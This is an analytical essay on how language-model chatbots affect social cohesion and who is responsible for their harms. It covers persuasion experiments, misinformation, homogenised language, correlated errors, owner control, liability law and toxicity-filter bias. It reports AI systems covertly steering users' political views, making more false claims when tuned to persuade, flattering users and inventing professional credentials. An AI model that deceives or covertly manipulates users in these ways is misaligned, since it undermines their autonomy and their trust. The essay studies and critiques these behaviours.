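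Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, counted signatures on real petitions. Chatbots increased signing considerably, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Most definitions of social cohesion include taking part in public life, so this increase could be a benefit, unless only one side can afford the chatbots.

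Participants in all these experiments were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

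| Experiment | People | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale on average; an estimated 15.9 for the most persuasive design |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | More than 2,300 | Likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris; likely Harris voters 1.51 towards Trump |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | 1,530 and 2,118 | About 10 points among opposing voters |
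| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 in the UK, in two studies | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed |
| Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 3,160 in the US, all groups | 1 percentage point more support for the side argued |
| Velez and colleagues, one open conversation | The same study | 21 percentage points more support |

The rows use different scales. A 3.9-point shift in how warmly people rate a candidate does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides.

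Hidden persuasion had little effect, largely because the subject rarely came up. After the first five weeks, the researchers began adding economic news and suggested topics to give the assistant more chances to raise it, but 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

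That conclusion is convincing for individual users but less reassuring about a model that nearly everyone uses, because a weak influence on most people could outweigh a strong influence on a few. If 2% of voters had one open conversation, and each conversation had the full effect, overall support would shift by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. Hidden persuasion of every voter would shift it by 1 point, although that estimate is very uncertain (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the experiment paid people to have ten conversations a week.

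Campaigns can also start the open conversations themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American campaigns experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. Campaigns have capable tools for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with opponents including elite debaters, four of them world champions.

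### A shared stock of facts

People who want different policies can still argue productively if they agree on some facts. The persuasion experiments are concerning because the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across conversations about British political issues, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. In the most persuasive designs, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0% across designs. Lin and colleagues also found, in all three countries, that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

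People seem to be persuaded by the number of claims a model makes rather than by the falsehoods among them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. Models seem to produce falsehoods because they run out of true claims when they have to make many. A developer could therefore make a model more truthful without necessarily making it less convincing.

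Language models can also help restore agreement on facts by persuading people with accurate information. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not weakened two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

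Later work has largely confirmed the result. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A follow-up in *PNAS Nexus*, which Waldron also describes, found that the arguments worked even when people thought they came from a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in machines.

Conversations with a language model can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other researchers had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. It was much less effective at promoting the conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information, and a corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Whether a persuasive model adds to a society's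 common knowledge or erodes it depends heavily on its instructions.

Chatbots certainly expose the public to false information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, reports that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates shortly before the American midterms, and the broadcasters' check of news answers in 2025 also showed such exposure. Neither shows that citizens now have fewer facts in common, which remains an inference. Testing it would take repeated surveys of what people believe and a way to separate the effect of chatbots from that of social media and partisan news.

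A widely used model could give people more beliefs in common, including false ones. If ten clerks each make a different mistake about a housing deadline, tenants who compare answers will notice that the dates differ. If the tenants all ask the same assistant and it wrongly tells them 30 June, comparing answers will make that date seem more certain.

### Narrower opinion and expression

The effects of chatbots on language are easier to observe. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development compared recordings of academic talks and podcasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in speech. This change happened outside any experiment, but it is harmless.

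Experiments on writing suggest a greater loss of variety. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative than those of unaided writers, but the stories were also more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that automatic suggestions made Indian participants' writing more like that of Americans. In both cases, the help could appeal to each writer while making the whole collection less varied.

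Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that if chatbots supply much of public language, people may become less able to express new or dissenting views. In Monti's account, people use shared words such as "fair", "shameful" and "dignified" to work out what they want and whether they ought to want it, and they revise those words by arguing with one another. A chatbot can use the same words but has no life of its own to interpret with them, and its developer can change how it uses them.

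Tenants in the city might ask the assistant to polish their complaints, and it might change "The landlord is freezing us out to make us leave" to "We are experiencing a heating issue". One such edit removes little, but after 500 of them, the councillors who read the complaints see a maintenance problem instead of a conflict over who gets to live in the building.

Researchers have observed changes in vocabulary and, in experiments, more uniform writing, but a narrowing of political opinion is still an inference. Monti also describes chatbots' use of moral language as erratic and dependent on context, which weakens the argument because an erratic influence would not push a whole society in one direction. The concern is stronger where a developer deliberately gives a model a consistent outlook, or where millions of people accept the same default wording.

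### The same rejection everywhere

Uniformity can also shut people out. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that one employer who rejects an applicant arbitrarily usually does not wrong them, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, they argue, its quirks can exclude the same person from a large part of the job market, and a quirk does not justify exclusion on that scale.

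Suppose five housing offices each wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. If all five use one identical model that always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance is 5%.

With 20,000 qualified people applying to every office, both arrangements produce 5,000 wrongful rejections. Under the first, about 4,500 people are wrongly rejected at least once, and almost certainly nobody is wrongly rejected by all five offices. Under the second, all five offices wrongly reject the same 1,000 people and no one else. An audit of any single office would find a 5% error rate in both cases, so only comparing the offices can reveal the problem.

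Five different models may still wrongly reject the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If all five models share a flaw that affects 1% of applicants, about that share will be rejected everywhere, which is 32,000 times the rate if the models' errors were independent.

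Creel and Hellman suggest breaking up the uniformity, for example by adding some randomness to decisions, since nobody can remove every arbitrary feature from an algorithm. But this would lead to more errors if the shared model is better than the alternatives. A shared model with an error rate of 1% would make only 1,000 wrongful rejections, a fifth of the earlier number, but would still exclude 200 people from all five offices. Having a caseworker review anyone whom several offices have rejected would help those 200 without making the other decisions worse.

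The worry is mainly about opportunity, but it plausibly affects social cohesion too. Someone turned away by one office may blame that office, but if every office turns them away, they have reason to think that society has no place for them. The arithmetic shows how such exclusion can happen, but it doesn't measure how many people have lost trust because of it.

### One company's power over public conversation

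In May 2025, before the antisemitic posts already described, Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball. In *Grok, Is This True?*, Kreuder (2025) concludes from this that a few changes to a chatbot's instructions can greatly alter what its users read. Kreuder objects to a chatbot's owner having that power, even if the owner never uses it.

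The argument draws on the republican tradition in philosophy, in which people are free only if they do not depend on someone else's arbitrary will. Kreuder imagines a student whose rich and capricious uncle pays for medical school. The uncle may never withdraw the money, but the student must live knowing that he could. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this relationship domination and defines it as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily in another person's choices. People who rely on a chatbot to check facts depend on its owner in a similar way.

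Monti applies Pettit's definition of domination to language. A company or government that controls a widely used model could fill public debate with its own evaluative vocabulary, which Monti calls "linguistic value capture". On this view, filtering certain political opinions is already domination, because the people affected have no say in it.

Newspaper owners have always had influence over their readers, but a chatbot owner's influence over users is harder to scrutinise. Everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same page and can criticise it, whereas a chatbot's replies are private, vary between users and can change without notice. Users can switch to another chatbot, and this competition reduces any one owner's power, though less than it seems to if several services run on the same underlying model.

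The experiment on hidden persuasion is a harder problem for Kreuder's argument, which requires that an owner could interfere, though not that one does. If eight weeks of deliberate effort barely changed people's views, the power to change opinions unnoticed may be small, at least on subjects that users seldom mention. Owners have more direct power when people do ask about a subject, because they decide which questions a chatbot refuses and which sources it relies on. The case for calling this domination is strongest where people have no practical alternative, as when a city closes its telephone line and tenants can use only the assistant.

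### Cohesion as an excuse for suppressing dissent

Those who hold power have often called their critics divisive. In his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail, Martin Luther King Jr. answered clergymen who wanted civil rights protesters to wait by contrasting "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" with a positive peace that includes justice. The campaign against segregation may well have lowered some people's sense of unity in the short term, but that was no reason to stop it. Surveys of trust can also mislead, because people who are afraid to complain may report that they trust their government.

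*The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) gives recent reasons to be careful about who decides which speech threatens public order. The Trump administration promised in January 2025 to restore freedom of speech. It then barred the Associated Press from press events for refusing to use the government's preferred place names, and began deportation proceedings against lawful immigrants over their online posts. Mei still wants room for regulation, and fears that American courts will strike down state laws against sexual deepfakes and political misinformation.

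The objection has little force against correcting false deadlines, varying the models that offices use or announcing changes to a chatbot's instructions, because none of these stops anyone from speaking. It is a strong reason to reject a rule that the assistant must refuse "divisive" requests. Suppose tenants in a cold building ask it for help writing a leaflet calling for a rent strike. The leaflet may anger the landlord and embarrass the city, and a refusal would keep things quieter. But tenants who organise a protest together show some of the trust and willingness to cooperate that researchers count as cohesion.

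## Who owes what to whom

A tenant who reads a slur or a false deadline has a complaint against someone only if that person or organisation had a duty to prevent it. For the housing assistant, at least four parties may have had such a duty: the developer, the city, the user who typed the question, and the state that sets the rules. What each owes depends on the type of duty and on what that party could have foreseen and controlled.

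### Doing harm and failing to prevent it

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force people to act, or to stop acting, only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Under this harm principle, a government may make a company fix a model that misleads tenants, but it may not stop an adult from asking a chatbot for comfort because officials think it unwise. Mill also regarded selling to the public as a social act because it affects other people's interests. A company therefore can't treat safety rules for its product as an intrusion into private life.

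Mill's harm principle limits what the state may do to people but doesn't settle what a company owes them. His distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it is more helpful here. He thought that people should answer for the first as a rule and for the second only in exceptional cases. Everyone has a duty not to push a stranger into a river, but the duty to pull one out falls on people who are nearby and able to help.

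When the city's assistant gives tenants a false deadline, the city itself has given out the wrong date, just as if it had sent them a misprinted leaflet. It has done more than fail to prevent an error, although a company can describe almost any bad output that way. If tenants instead get the wrong date from a general chatbot that the city doesn't run, the city has done nothing to them. It still has some duty to protect them, because it knows the real deadline and can put up a notice at almost no cost.

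Tom Beauchamp and James Childress included both kinds of duty in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the best-known textbook of medical ethics. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not harming), beneficence (preventing harm and doing good) and justice. Nonmaleficence also rules out exposing people to careless risks. A surgeon who closes a wound without counting the sponges has failed to take due care even if no sponge is left inside, and so has a city that launches an assistant without testing the dates it gives.

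Beneficence towards strangers is more limited. Beauchamp and Childress think we must rescue someone who faces a serious loss if our help is necessary and likely to work, and if the burden on us is small compared with what the other person gains. Suppose a tenant asking an assistant about a repair mentions that bailiffs are coming tomorrow. This case meets the conditions, so the assistant should give the emergency number even though the tenant didn't ask for it.

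The analogy with medicine has limits. Unlike a patient, who usually consents to treatment, a family described in a caseworker's summary never agreed to be included. None of the four principles of medical ethics is about social cohesion, since doctors mostly treat one person at a time.

### Strict duties and duties that leave latitude

Kant distinguished perfect duties, which leave no room for choice, from imperfect duties, which require people to adopt an aim but let them decide how and how far to pursue it. The duty not to make a false promise is perfect, while the duty to help others is imperfect because nobody can help everyone. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill connected this distinction with rights. Someone who breaches a perfect duty wrongs a particular person, who can demand better treatment, whereas no particular beggar has a right to charity from a given passer-by.

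The city has a strict duty not to mark applicants down for their dialect, and each applicant can hold the city to it. The city also has a duty to help residents understand housing law, but it can choose how. If it pays for evening classes, for example, a resident who would have preferred short videos has no grievance.

Strict duties are awkward to apply to an LLM because it draws its words partly at random, and no developer can guarantee that it will never produce a slur. Such duties are best understood as applying strictly to people's choices. The city may never decide to demean tenants, and it may not leave a known fault in place when it can afford to repair it. It may choose between repairs, such as copying deadlines from its records or sending such questions to a clerk. It also owes something to each person whom the remaining errors reach, because a low error rate does not make up for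 the error that person received.

### Matching outputs to duties

Yi, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, matched the risks of large models to moral theories. They wrote that bias breaks Rawls's principle of justice, that misinformation violates truthfulness as understood in virtue ethics, and that toxic language goes against the ethics of care, a theory that puts caring relationships at the centre of morality. They gave each match only part of a sentence and no argument, which is understandable in a survey of a whole field.

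A more serious weakness is that Yi and colleagues assign each harm its own ethical theory. Someone who rejects the ethics of care would then have no objection to slurs, although Kantians and utilitarians object to them too. The virtue of truthfulness also doesn't settle whether the developer or the city must correct a false date. Yi and colleagues themselves complain that many AI ethics guidelines are too vague to guide developers.

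The table below starts from duties rather than theories, since people with different theories can accept the same duty for different reasons. Besides the duties to prevent harm and respect autonomy, it includes a duty to treat people as equals, because a slur can wrong someone without harming or deceiving them.

| Type of output | Value threatened | Duty breached | Person wronged | Duty holder | Remedy |
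|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic reply | Dignity | Treat people as equals; prevent harm | The person it demeans, who may not be the reader | Deployer; developer for faults it knew about | Signed correction, then a repair |
| Discriminatory recommendation | Equality | Treat people as equals; prevent harm | The applicant it puts at a disadvantage | Deployer; developer for bias in the model | Fresh decision by a person |
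| False or overconfident advice | Autonomy | Prevent harm; respect autonomy | The user who receives it | Deployer for local facts; developer for confident guessing | Correct answer, and restoration of what the user lost |
| False claim about someone | Dignity | Prevent harm | The subject of the claim | Whoever publishes it or acts on it | Correction to everyone who read it |
| Flattery or hidden steering | Autonomy | Respect autonomy | The user | Developer for flattery from training; deployer for steering it ordered | Honest account of the options, and a chance to reverse the decision |
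| The same error in many services | Social cohesion; equality | Prevent harm | Anyone shut out everywhere | Developers and the state | Human review, and comparison between services |

**Toxic replies.** A slur in a model's reply is wrong even if nobody believes it, because it breaches the duty to treat people as equals. The duty to prevent harm also applies if the slur causes distress or lowers a family's standing with its caseworker. Responsibility falls first on the deployer, because only the deployer can disown the reply.

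An applicant who complains about a discriminatory recommendation is objecting to a decision, so an apology that leaves the decision in place doesn't resolve the complaint. The developer shares the city's duty to the applicant because the city can't change the model's weights.

**False or overconfident advice** can breach both duties, or either one alone. A tenant who relies on a false deadline may lose a place in the queue, which is a harm. The duty to respect autonomy forbids deception but not innocent mistakes, so a false date breaches it only if the city knowingly presents guesses as facts. The city can do that without harming anyone, as with the tenant who had already applied in May. Advice can also contribute to harm while respecting the tenant's autonomy. Suppose an assistant replies that the deadline is probably 30 June, warns that it isn't sure and gives a number to call. If a tenant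 doesn't call and misses the deadline, the reply contributed to the harm, but the tenant knew enough to decide whether to take the risk.

When a language model makes a false claim about someone, the correction has to reach everyone who read the claim. A rental applicant, for example, may be refused a home because a model invented an eviction.

Flattering or steering users wrongs them even if the decision they make turns out well. The remedy depends on whether the decision can be reversed. For example, if a city's assistant encouraged a tenant to give up a flat, the city should let the tenant withdraw the notice.

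Nobody can personally complain about a slight decline in social trust, but an applicant can complain if five housing offices all reject them because of the same flaw in a shared language model. No single office can see the pattern, so the state and the model's developers have to look for it.

### Developer, deployer, user and state

The developer can foresee a model's general tendencies, such as guessing at facts that were rare in its training data, but it can't know one city's deadline. It alone controls the weights. Because it earns money from many customers, it can also pay for tests that no single customer could afford.

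The city knows the deadline, which questions tenants ask and what they lose when an answer is wrong. It writes the assistant's instructions, decides whether a caseworker checks the recommendations, and can switch the assistant off. The city also benefits from the assistant. Suppose it saves $400,000 a year in staff time, and helping the 240 tenants it misled that year takes $300 of a caseworker's time each, or $72,000 in total. It would be unfair for the city to keep the whole saving and leave those tenants with the consequences.

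Users normally control only what they ask. A tenant who asks a chatbot when applications close has no duty beyond glancing at a clear warning. Someone who spends 45 minutes provoking a chatbot into an insult has little ground to complain about it. A user who has Grok make fake sexual images of a politician does wrong, but that doesn't excuse a company that could foresee and block such requests.

The state can require tests and compare services in ways that private parties can't. It can foresee widespread faults only if companies report them, so it needs to require reports. A city that runs an assistant is itself a public authority, so the lack of instructions from a regulator would be a poor excuse for not checking the assistant's dates.

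More than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. If either of two people could easily have stopped a runaway cart, each is fully answerable for failing to stop it. A contract between the city and the developer can settle who pays in the end, but it can't reduce what they owe the tenant.

### The responsibility gap

Nobody at the city or the developer chose the words "30 June", so it is hard to say who is answerable for them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this difficulty the responsibility gap in 2004. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, repeats one of Matthias's examples, in which a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. Nobody seems answerable, because the manufacturer could neither control nor predict what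 the lift would learn, and we usually excuse people for events of that kind.

Critics such as Daniel Tigard deny that there is a gap. They argue that some losses are accidents, and that in other cases somebody should have tested more or paid more attention. This argument is strong for the housing assistant. The city can't predict which answers will be wrong, but at an error rate of 3% it can expect about 600 false dates a year. Being unable to predict each error doesn't excuse an organisation that knew the rate or could have measured it.

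Löhr argues that chatbots create a further gap even if the critics are right about lifts and cars. If a friend assures you that your bank opens on Sundays, the friend owes the truth to you in particular, and you in particular can demand an explanation if the statement is false. A chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone an explanation. Several philosophers hold that the chatbot's owner owes it instead, but Löhr thinks we can't make sense of our conversations with chatbots unless we attribute the commitments to the chatbots themselves. Löhr concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our concept of responsibility to include them, and prefers the second option.

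Löhr is right that the obligation is to a particular person. A city that lowers its average error rate still owes the misled tenant an answer. But where an institution is responsible for what its chatbot says, there is little reason to assign the obligation to the chatbot. A passenger who gets the wrong ticket from a machine has a claim against the railway, and the machine couldn't pay a refund anyway. Similarly, even if the city's chatbot can produce an apology, only the city can accept a late application.

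A gap in responsibility is more plausible when a general chatbot fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even then, somebody has to bear the loss, and a company that profits from an unpredictable product is a better candidate than the person who happened to use it.

### Human rights principles and court rulings

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under them, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help repair it. If its product is only linked to the harm through a customer, it should use its influence over that customer. A developer whose model disadvantages dialect speakers in every city contributes to the harm, while a developer whose customer wrote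 discriminatory instructions may only be linked to it. States keep their human rights obligations when they contract out a public service, so the city can't pass its duties to the developer. The principles aren't binding law, and they don't give a tenant a new right to sue.

Aesthetify, a German beauty clinic, made a version of the responsibility gap argument in court and lost. Its directors work as doctors and appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, although neither had completed specialist training, and offered an appointment. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in favour of Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that had sued.

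The company had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no false statements about the directors, and that users know such systems make mistakes. The judges treated the chatbot as the company's tool, not as a third party. The company had chosen to use it and had set its limits. After the complaint, an instruction and a keyword filter had easily stopped the false answers, which the judges took as proof of control. They also found the error foreseeable, since people considering cosmetic surgery obviously ask about qualifications. In response to the argument that users know about such mistakes, the judges thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's.

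Treating a later repair as evidence of earlier control risks hindsight bias, because a filter is easy to write once somebody has pointed out the word to block. The finding on foreseeability avoids this problem and fits the city well, since a housing office should expect tenants to ask about deadlines.

The remedy was modest. The court forbade the company to repeat the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the association €260 for the cost of its warning letter. It did not decide what happens when a user's leading question provokes the error. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

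DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian decision. In that case, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that a linked page gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. This is the closest precedent for the misled tenants, because an individual relied on an answer and got compensation for the loss.

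The subject of a false statement can also have a legal claim. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held a search engine's operator directly liable for AI-generated overviews that contained false statements about companies. The court treated the overviews as the operator's own content, so the operator couldn't rely on the protection that European law gives to hosts and search engines.

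### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia's parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026. The courts in Hamm and Canada judged particular statements, while the Australian law is about how a service manages risk. The Australian Government's May issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), explains that services will not be liable for individual instances of harmful content, but will breach the duty if they fail to take reasonable steps to maintain effective systems. Frequent failures can be evidence of a breach. The planned scope included many chatbots.

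The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) requires a service to do what is "reasonably practicable". This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, what the service knows or should know, and whether the cost of prevention is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test therefore combines foreseeability and control. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the final law also requires services to assess their risks in writing every year.

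The Australian government originally left enforcement of the Digital Duty of Care to a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. To win the Greens' votes in the Senate, it agreed to let individuals and groups sue for breaches and raised the fines to A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, which also mentions a separate body for complaints). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that people will be able to claim damages for harm from AI services as well as social media. The legal scholar Tina Popa points out in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) that the original framework aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated right to compensation when prevention failed. The right to sue fills that gap by letting the person wronged receive damages,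 whereas fines punish the company but go to the state.

The duty takes effect in a year, so no court has applied it yet. Taylor (2026) writes in *Digital duty of care laws* that the right to sue is still to come, and mentions claims for recognised psychological harm.

The law also covers chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them in place of human relationships. It doesn't forbid children to use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. A friendly homework tutor would probably be acceptable, but a companion app that urged a lonely twelve-year-old to skip a party and keep chatting would not. Mill excluded children from the harm principle because they still need others to protect them from their own actions, so this rule is easier to defend for children than it would be for adults.

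The draft's list of serious harms includes threats, incitement to suicide and support for terrorism, but not false advice or unfair rankings. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the draft was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or fundamental rights. The opposition senator Sarah Henderson objected that the bill relied on "undefined concepts of harm" and undermined free expression. Both criticisms have some merit, because the list is narrow but a minister can add to it.

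### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defects even if they were not careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, which differs from a strict duty in Kant's sense. Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive avoids much of the responsibility gap because claimants do not have to show that anyone was at fault.

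A deployer that substantially modifies a model can count as its manufacturer, so a city that retrains one may take on a manufacturer's liability. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Purely financial losses and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive.

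| Rule | Tenant with a false deadline | Applicant marked down for dialect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Should have access to a remedy | Should have access to a remedy | Endorsed in 2011; not binding |
| Hamm ruling | Helpful reasoning, but about commercial statements | Not relevant | Appeal allowed; not final in June |
| Australian duty of care | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Passed; takes effect in a year |
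| EU product liability | Lost place in a queue not covered | Discrimination alone not covered | Applies to new products from 9 December |

The tenants would therefore have a better chance under older law. According to the Australian Government's *AI and Australian law*, an organisation is negligent if it owes people a duty of care, fails to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to them, and causes that harm through its failure. A tenant who lost a flat because of an untested assistant could try to prove negligence. The dialect applicant would probably need discrimination law, and would have to show that dialect is closely tied to a protected trait such as ethnic origin.

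### The 240 misled tenants

The city can find out which 600 answers were wrong by comparing its records with the official dates, but not which 240 tenants acted on them without checking. So it should write to all 600 tenants, in the language each one used, since 280 of the errors were in minority languages. The letter should give the correct date and accept responsibility. Anyone who missed the deadline because of the error should be able to apply late and take the place in the queue they would have had. If the flat has already been let, the city may only be able to offer money. The 360 tenants who checked need no compensation, but they should know about the errors because they may use the assistant again.

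The developer owes the city a clear warning that its model's answers about local facts are unreliable, a way to mark doubtful answers, and notice of similar faults that other customers report. If it advertised the model as reliable for official deadlines, it shares the blame for missed deadlines. If its manual warned against using the model for deadlines without a link to official records, the city bears most of the blame.

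The city can show that it met its duty to prevent harm with a test of deadline questions from before the launch and regular checks afterwards. If 1,500 randomly chosen answers after the repair contain no false date, the true error rate is probably below

3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%

or 40 errors in 20,000 questions. The duty to respect autonomy needs different evidence, namely that tenants could tell guesses from facts. Suppose the city had adopted the warning on 2,000 doubtful answers. Of the marked answers, 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% would be wrong, compared with 200 ÷ 18,000 ≈ 1.1% of the others, so the warning would give tenants real information. The developer's evidence is the set of test results and warnings that it gave the city, with dates. Copies of the letters, and a count of the late applications accepted, would show whether the city repaired the damage.

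### The 18-point gap

If 500 households a year apply in the dialect and the assistant recommends 42% of them, it doesn't recommend the other 290. The paired audit suggests that it would have recommended about 90 of those (18% of 500) if they had written in standard English, but nobody can tell which 90. The city therefore owes all 290 a fresh decision from a caseworker who hasn't seen the assistant's recommendation. Some of the 90 may not qualify, but each of them has a claim to a decision based on need. Until the assistant passes a new audit, staff should make the recommendations. The duty not to discriminate is strict, so saving money doesn't justify leaving a known bias in place.

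The developer owes it to its customers to test the model on several dialects before release and to publish the results. It also owes them a repair to the model, because new instructions from the city may not remove a bias in the weights. Ignorance of such bias has been a weak excuse since 2024, when Hofmann and colleagues published their dialect study in *Nature*.

To show that the repair worked, the city should set a standard before the new audit, for example that the whole 95% interval for the gap must lie within 3 points of zero. Suppose the assistant recommends only the standard English version in 12 of 400 new pairs and only the dialect version in 10. The gap is 0.5 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 2.8, so the assistant passes. With only 100 pairs and the same rate of disagreement, the interval would be twice as wide and the result inconclusive.

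The city's emails and minutes would show how officials responded to the first audit. If they saw it in March and stopped using the recommendations in April, they took the applicants seriously. If they were still using the assistant to rank applicants in November, the city shares the blame for the gap with the developer.

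## When preventing one harm causes another

A stricter filter on the assistant is the quickest way for the city to protect tenants from insults. But it would also block more acceptable replies, and many of the tenants who would lose those replies are the ones the city wanted to protect.

### Filters that misread dialects and identities

A toxicity filter is usually a separate model that gives a text a score, for example from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it. Developers have often trained filters on texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, so the filters also learned the labellers' mistakes.

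*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the early research. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The labellers were part of the cause, since those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the dialect as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic. Filters also wrongly flagged text that mentioned groups by name, because those names appear so often in abusive training examples. In 2021 a popular scoring service rated a significant number of American drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

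In 2021, Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used toxicity scores to reduce a language model's toxic output. The scores improved, but the model became worse at handling text in minority dialects and text about marginalised groups. When the scoring tool still rated the modified model's output as toxic, human readers often disagreed.

Later systems have repeated much of this. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial filters and found that they often relied on the mere presence of words such as "black". The filters blocked too many replies opposing hate speech, too many reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use) and too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hatred in coded language. Moving the blocking threshold can't fix both problems,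 because a lower threshold catches more coded hatred but also blocks more harmless text. Some of the filter versions tested dated from 2023.

Many platforms are now replacing such filters with LLMs that apply a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether this helps with reclaimed slurs. They used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the eight LLM systems reliably matched these judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Systems built for moderation had no clear advantage over general models. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

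The general models in that test, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are no longer current, and newer ones may do better. Some of the disagreement may also be unavoidable, because the community members judged each post assuming its author belonged to the group, which a filter usually can't determine from one post.

The housing assistant has the same problem even though the filter checks only its draft replies. The assistant often repeats part of a tenant's message to confirm what they need, so the filter still scores the tenant's dialect. If a tenant reports that a neighbour shouted a slur on the stairs, an accurate draft quotes the slur, and the filter may block that draft.

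### The city's two filters

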